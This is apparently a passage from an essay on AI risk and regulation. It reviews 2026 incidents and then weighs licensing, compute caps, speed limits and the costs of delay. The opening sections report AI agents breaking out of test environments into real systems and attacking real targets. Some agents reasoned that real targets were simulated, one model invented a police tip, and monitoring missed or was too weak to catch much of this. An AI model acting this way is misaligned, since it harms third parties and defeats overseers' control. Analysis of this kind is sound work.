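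At least one agent refused. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the reasoning in which the agent described the activity as malicious, and asks for the agent's name so that people can honour it.

The counts are solid because the investigators could check them against the messages, but the account of why the agents acted as they did deserves less confidence. The records were so long that the investigators had to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught these copies making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and admitted that they might have missed deliberate lies. OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material.

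### What the overseers missed

The agents were far from superintelligent. They spent days and a lot of computing power trying to get past a check that did not exist, and they sometimes crashed their own machines. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, told Henrys that his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models. The incident therefore can't confirm premise 2, which is about systems much more capable than their overseers, but it does show that overseers can lose control of systems without that advantage.

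OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but in early July its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. A more intelligent overseer might also have missed the problem if the warning had never reached it. The agents' advantages were speed and numbers. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, far more than a security team could read as they appeared.

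Some safeguards were off during the incident, so it is limited evidence about AI products. The investigators thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for public models would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But the test environment's isolation was supposed to work without those filters, and it failed twice in two weeks. Laboratories also have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off to learn how dangerous a model is, so the same weakness in protection will recur with every new model.

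One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Optimists can point out that the victim, Hugging Face, caught the intruders within days using freely available AI models. Both views are reasonable, because Hugging Face stopped the attack, but only after the agents had got in and copied private code.

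### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers searched their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. In all four, Claude was in a security test built by the same outside partner, who had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Here too, Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards.

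These cases are the closest thing to McGinnis's blundering machine. The models mistook a real system for a simulated one because their instructions contained false information about where they were, so the mistake did not require stupidity. A superintelligence could make the same kind of error, although it would presumably be better at noticing clues.

The incidents are also evidence of slow detection. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records, but that search missed a set of records from tests with internet access. The fourth case dated from January but was not discovered until August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

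People disagreed about what the cases showed about the models' goals. The critic Nathan Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had told Congress the cases were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and had later retreated from that position. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

A test of another Anthropic model makes the misconfiguration defence harder to sustain. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When that failed, the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when researchers followed this up, the model often continued even after they told it that the target was a real person who had nothing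 to do with the test and could be harmed. The model frequently acknowledged the risk, and in its reasoning it often treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing.

Anthropic also reran the episode from shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of these repeats, while three other models attacked in 0 to 13 percent. The original attempt failed, and the safeguards were again off. Still, such a large difference between models suggests that the situation alone does not explain the behaviour. It also gives developers some reason for hope, since a model's training seems to matter a great deal.

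Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked a real system during pre-release testing, and Kumari names Muse Spark as the model in a similar incident. Including the earlier break-in by one of Google's models, four leading developers have had such incidents in one year.

Not all the cases involved security tests. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police. According to Exame, the model had been asked to demonstrate how to interact with web pages, and its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not forbid submitting forms. The message was classed as spam and never reached the investigation. This was a small, ordinary failure of judgement, but it happened during a task that would have seemed harmless.

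### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment risk from the company's own models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

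In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

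The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. The review is more credible because Anthropic let it appear despite how critical it was.

If a system is safe only because its abilities are limited, that safety ends when it outgrows those limits. In the simple calculation above, a system that cannot evade its overseers has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, but that reason weakens as its chance of evading them rises. Good alignment would not weaken in this way as the system became more capable. If METR is right, developers will need better evidence about their models' goals, or stronger containment, before the models become much more capable.

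They may not have long. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up its own development.

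## How a government could slow or stop AGI development

Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety work takes time. A society that builds each generation of AI before it knows how to make that generation safe may eventually build one it cannot control. AI systems might do most of the safety research, but they would need time for it too.

Carlsmith complains that opponents of restraint rarely address the argument that humanity might survive only by slowing down. If they admit this possibility and still refuse to slow down, then in that situation "our plan is to die". This is a little unfair to people who reject restraint because they think it would fail or make things worse. The argument better supports having the option to wait, which Carlsmith calls building the brakes, because a society can create that option before it agrees on when to use it.

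### Halting progress and approving the next step

Carlsmith distinguishes between red-lighting, which halts further progress, and green-lighting, which approves the next step once a developer has shown that step is safe enough. A government could red-light development quickly, but before green-lighting it, officials would have to decide which safety measures are enough and who will inspect them.

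A halt is simpler than an approval system because officials only have to recognise forbidden work. An approval system requires a safety standard, people able to apply it, and safety research on fairly capable models in the meantime. Carlsmith still wants governments to plan for approval because he doubts they could sustain a halt for decades. If nobody did safety research during the halt, the danger would be much the same when it ended. He envisions a series of checkpoints, with the rules applying again at each new level of ability.

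The standard for approval also has to account for the people who would die during a delay. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and that safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it would prevent all of them, but building it today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If a year of safety work cuts that risk to 18 percent, waiting raises a person's chance of survival from 80 to 81.4 percent (0.9925 × 0.82). Later, another year of work might cut the risk only from 5 to 4.7 percent, and waiting would then lower the chance of survival from 95 to 94.6 percent.

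The second result changes if what matters is humanity's survival instead of one person's. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, and at that rate the later wait is also worthwhile, but barely. He gives great weight to future generations and concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably wait several years. By the same reasoning, he warns against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement before anyone may proceed. Both calculations depend on how fast safety work reduces the risk from AI, which nobody has measured.

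Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic rules than about agreements between rival states, because governments ordinarily make competitors coordinate. A government has six main instruments, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who decides | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | An agency or outside testers | A finished model with advanced abilities | Hand over the model for tests |
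| Power to block a release | A regulator, with appeal to a court | Test results that show an unacceptable risk | Withhold or withdraw the model |
| Licensing before training | A regulator | A plan for a large training run | Get permission before starting |
| Cap on training compute | Whoever sets the number | A run larger than the cap | Make the run smaller |
| Speed limit on AI-run research | The legislature, with inspectors | Completion of a new frontier model | Wait before using it to build the next one |
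| Ban on superintelligence | The legislature, with an agency to enforce it | Work on a system that fits the definition | Stop the work |

### Testing before release

The United States has a voluntary version of the weakest instrument. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The first users after that would be "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help.

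A developer can avoid all this by declining, although Levi and colleagues think that declining might make it harder to win government contracts. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not trigger it.

Making the test compulsory would close the first gap, but a test before release comes late if the danger is loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out in an article for Noahpinion that companies also appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A developer that never released its most capable model would not have to submit it for testing.

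### Power to block a release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model above a threshold of training compute would have to be tested by a qualified outsider for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The law would also include protection against political favouritism.

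The Senate has considered a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block certain unsafe models, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

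AI testers have nothing comparable to the mature science of why aircraft fail that aviation regulators can draw on. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models even with the company's cooperation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conclude that judging models case by case will fail, and that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because testers can measure fairly directly whether a model helps with one, and finding even one serious danger would justify blocking the model.

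Companies could also game reporting requirements. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could easily satisfy any risk-report requirement on paper. His example is that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another as its working policy. Having two documents does not prove that the company behaved worse than it promised, but it suggests that regulators should check conduct as well as reports.

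Amodei's later proposals partly fill the gap in safeguards before a model's release. By November, he wanted companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### Licensing before training

Licensing requires developers to get officials' approval before proceeding with a model, whereas a power to block lets them proceed unless officials object. Uncertainty and delay therefore work against the developer under licensing. Altman proposed such a license in 2023, and Carlsmith favours a similar rule that would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that the developer had met clear safety standards, with a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

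Licensing before training could prevent accidents inside the company, but a regulator could not yet test the model, and predicting its abilities is a poor substitute for testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which stage of progress. The regulator would therefore have to judge the developer's precautions, such as its security and its plans for stopping a run, and use some measure of size to decide which runs need a license.

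A developer could try to evade the rule by getting a license for a modest model and then greatly improving it with further training. Regulators could respond by counting all later training towards the limit and by licensing the work in stages, with tests between stages. They would then have to make repeated decisions and would need access to the company's computers throughout.

### Why a cap on training compute weakens

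A compute cap legally limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model, so regulators don't have to judge the model's abilities. Large runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. That is about two-fifths of the number OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Few companies make such chips, so governments also have some control over who gets them.

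However, developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a government capped training runs at C operations, the best permitted run after t years would be as capable as a run of C × 6^t operations when the cap began. To hold ability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to C / 6^t.

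| Years after the cap begins | Starting-year equivalent of a run of 10^26 operations | Cap needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, the fixed cap would allow models as capable as those that needed 36 times as much computing when the cap began. Lowering the cap each year would solve that problem but make evasion easier. If 10^27 operations take 200,000 chips, then 2.8 × 10^24 operations take only about 560 chips for the same time, and far more organisations could obtain that many.

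The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only tripled each year, a run at the cap would match 9 × 10^26 operations after two years, a quarter of the figure above. A cap might also slow the improvement itself if it covered the experiments researchers use to find better methods. But even if efficiency grew sixfold a year, runs capped at one-tenth the size of the largest current runs would take about 15 months to match them. Such a cap could therefore allow some time for safety work, but it would not halt development for good.

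A cap of 10^26 operations already appears too high, because if imposed at the start of 2026 it would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of them with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. Transformer cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less computing than its predecessor in its first and largest stage of training.

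### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text instead of how much computing went into it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For each token, researchers calculate −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

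Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He proposed this as an industry standard, but a regulator could use the same measures. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics when it began using a model with a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

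A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because loss measures the result directly. But it would miss most of the later training, which leaves the loss unchanged. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. His best evidence compares loss with an index that combines results from many tests of ability. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

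Kaplan also expects developers to game any limit on loss. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, so the limit could encourage the kind of score-seeking seen in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture the gains from reasoning, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot use to test other models. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who still thought the measure was much better than compute alone for setting the pace.

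Kaplan's evidence against a limit on loss alone is convincing, but Pachocki asked for other measurements too. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. A regulator could require a review when a model crossed any of several thresholds. This would be harder for developers to game than a single threshold, but more models would need a review.

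### Speed limits on AI-run research

The greatest worry about pace is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent the fully automated form of it. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*).

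Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. This would slow development a great deal if automated research could otherwise produce a new generation every week, but much less at the current pace. It also sets no limit on how much more capable each generation can be. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the whole plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

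A developer could get around the wait by continuing to use its previous model for research, describing a new model as a minor update, or exploiting exemptions. Anthropic is trying a self-imposed 14-day wait that exempts alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that the company decides what counts as such work. Even a company acting in good faith would find that hard to decide. Google DeepMind's experiment with debate, for example, was safety research, but it also made a model better at mathematics.

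Inspectors would need to see how much research the AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power between uses. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it wanted to keep competitors from learning things that could speed up their work. A government could give inspectors a legal right to see such evidence in confidence, but METR found that even people who saw it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

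The Institute for Progress suggests restricting only the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move people and computers to safety work and practical uses of AI. It argues that this need not slow innovation overall. That is plausible for a short restriction, since many industries have barely begun to use existing models, but less likely for a long one, because later applications would depend on models that the restriction had kept companies from building.

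### A ban on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and until it has strong public support. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a red light with conditions for a green one. The conditions are strict, and Carlsmith would worry that consensus might come long after further delay had stopped being worthwhile. In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act before another warning shot, because a ban may become impossible later (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

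Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the idea into a bill that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

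The bill's reach would depend on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition would cover AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers some models already on sale.

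A ban defined by ability has the same problem as a license, because developers may not know that a system fits the definition until they have built it and the danger already exists. The bill's pause addresses this by stopping advanced development before any system fits the definition, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from the pause. But the pause would also stop many systems that would never have become dangerous. Aguirre's narrower ban would allow more of these systems, although Carlsmith expects them to make up for less of the lost benefit than Aguirre hopes.

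A company could try to evade a ban by keeping its models just short of the legal definition, hiding its best results or moving abroad. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements to address companies moving abroad. Long prison sentences would probably deter large companies, which have many employees who could report them. They would be less effective against small groups once efficiency gains had made the necessary computing cheap.

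### What the law requires now

No general federal US law requires permission to train or release a frontier model. The June order explicitly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, although the government used export controls against an Anthropic model the same month. Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also announced that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so he may have been using the term to mean AI in general. The White House has since made a voluntary accord with AI companies.

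Congress has not filled the gap. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner sought the Senate's unanimous consent to pass a bill giving the government 45 days of access to models before their release. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection was enough to defeat the request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was also negotiating the draft that included blocking power. Those talks had stalled by the same day, and he and Senator Amy Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

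States have gone further, but mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it does not let officials block a release. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's figures most 2026 Claude models seem to fall outside it. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

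The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. It presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine providers and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That last power is close to the blocking power in the Senate draft, but the Act does not require a license before training. Levi and colleagues call the American approach comparatively light-touch.

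American law may change after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representatives from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits of recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported such a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

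## The case that regulators would do more harm than good

Congress could make people less safe by passing any of these measures. Critics of premise 5, that governments can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost, have quite different views of AI. McGinnis distrusts agencies with wide discretion. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock describe as a policy under which the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did in factories, with people in control throughout. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they say governments need not choose between regulation and innovation, but they oppose requiring licenses to build powerful AI.

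### Precaution and the harm done by delay

McGinnis objects that the precautionary principle gives too little weight to the good an innovation would do. Deaths from a disease that a delayed invention would have cured matter as much as deaths the invention would have caused. He adds that the principle is self-defeating. Regulation also carries risks, because it slows innovation and leaves society with less wealth for dealing with disasters. Nobody can prove in advance that a new agency is harmless, so applying the principle consistently would mean forbidding the agency too. Critics often cite nuclear power, where Winter and Bullock think regulatory barriers have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

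This defeats the strictest version of the principle, which Winter and Bullock also call bad policy. The European Union's milder version has regulators weigh the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars defend strict precaution only for catastrophes, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits could also be infinite, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Infinite values on both sides can't be meaningfully compared, so finite numbers are more useful.

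The historical evidence is also inconclusive. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects society to regulate AI too heavily because he sees that as the general historical pattern, so he hesitates to push for more regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues instead that regulation has helped countries keep a technological lead in fields from nuclear power to biotechnology. Nuclear power can support either view, depending on how many accidents the rules prevented, which nobody can observe.

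In *Freedom First*, the lawyer Marc Friedman (2026) would reverse the burden of proof. He wants anyone who restricts freedom to show that the restriction is necessary and narrow. This is close to applying the precautionary principle to regulation instead of AI, and it has the same weakness. When evidence is scarce, whoever carries the burden loses, so the rule decides the question before anyone has considered it.

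Narayanan and Kapoor draw on liberal political theory to make a related argument that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to prefer measures that people with different beliefs can accept. But the people who would bear the risk of a catastrophe never agreed to that risk and could also reasonably reject it.

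### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy all the value of the future, and that a year's delay costs 1 percent of that value. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and q the chance if they wait a year. Going ahead is worth 1 − p, and waiting is worth 0.99 × (1 − q). Waiting is therefore better when

    p − q > 0.01 × (1 − q)

When the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about one percentage point. When the risk is high, a slightly smaller reduction is enough, because delay loses nothing if a catastrophe would have prevented the benefits anyway. At a 20 percent risk, the break-even reduction is about 0.8 points. Someone who puts the total risk at half a percent can't justify the delay, even if a year of safety work would remove the risk completely.

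The 1 percent is an assumption that fits a future of a hundred equally good years. If the future lasts a million such years, one year is a millionth of it, and almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting. Bostrom made this argument for putting safety ahead of speed in 2003, but in his latest paper he examines what follows if only people now alive count.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence with risky heart surgery. Refusing the operation is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually join them. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Medicine developed by a superintelligence might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance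 that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

    (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is this high because the calculation compares launching now with never launching and assumes the medical breakthrough. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A person who accepts the 97 percent figure may still want to wait for a safer launch, so Bostrom also works out when to stop waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

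    (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work halves the risk each year, r is about 0.69 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 3.4 percent. If it removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the launch should come at 18.6 percent, because further waiting would cost more life than it saved. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
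|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little.

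One simplification makes short delays look too expensive. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But most of those deaths lie decades ahead, and the current yearly rate is the 0.75 percent that Carlsmith uses. This matters a great deal for a one-year delay when the risk starts at 20 percent:

| What counts | Share lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to justify it |
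|---|---|---|
| A future of 100 equal years | 1% | 0.8 points |
| A future of a million equal years | 0.0001% | 0.00008 points |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 2 points |
| People now alive, at the current death rate | 0.75% | 0.6 points |

So even someone who ignores future generations should accept a year's delay if it cuts a 20 percent risk to 19 percent.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work speeds up once researchers have a real AGI to study. In most cases, the best course in these models is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He notes that old, ill and poor people generally gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He doesn't claim that any of this supports a particular policy, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*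 he wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model. Estimates of its probability therefore differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, in that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, a question that further measurements could settle.

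Critics are right that nobody should treat the estimates as measurements, but a break-even calculation doesn't require measurements. It shows what a person has to believe before delay makes sense. Officials still have to allow or forbid the next model, even if they decline to put a number on the risk.

### Rules that date and standards that are too vague

McGinnis thinks neither rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, nor standards, such as a duty to drive safely, can work for AI research. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and a standard vague enough to cover every danger would let officials stop almost anything. Investors would then avoid work that an agency might unpredictably shut down.

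Earlier technology rules give him some support. In the 1990s the United States limited exported software to weak, 40-bit encryption keys. Freethink's *Governing AGI* says companies did not want to maintain two versions, so the weaker one became the default everywhere, including in the United States. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

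Rules can also misclassify what they regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of treating all AI in hiring as high-risk, although one tool may reject applicants while another only turns scanned forms into text. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticises proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companions remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to software. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and people may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings.

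Winter and Bullock would address the problem of rules going out of date by letting an agency define which models count as frontier models, because an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and rules that require companies to manage a risk but let them choose how. Frazier wants sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

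These remedies give up some predictability, so they only partly resolve McGinnis's dilemma. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 contained a definition that officials could update. Legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure startups, which suggests that companies sometimes prefer a fixed rule, even one that will become outdated, to an official's discretion. Regulation can also encourage investment by removing doubt about what the law allows. Narayanan and Kapoor cite small drones, whose use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. McGinnis's objection is strongest against detailed rules on how to build a model and has little force against a duty to report that a system has escaped its test environment, because that duty does not depend on how the system works.

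### What officials get blamed for

McGinnis expects a licensing agency to be far too cautious because of the incentives its officials face. They face public anger when a product they licensed causes an accident, but usually none when they refuse a product that would have saved lives, because the public doesn't know what it has missed.

Suppose officials must decide whether to approve 100 AI systems. Ninety-nine would each save two lives, one would kill 50 people, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Approving them all would save a net 148 lives (198 − 50). But officials who expect blame for the 50 deaths and no credit for the 198 people saved have good reason to refuse them all.

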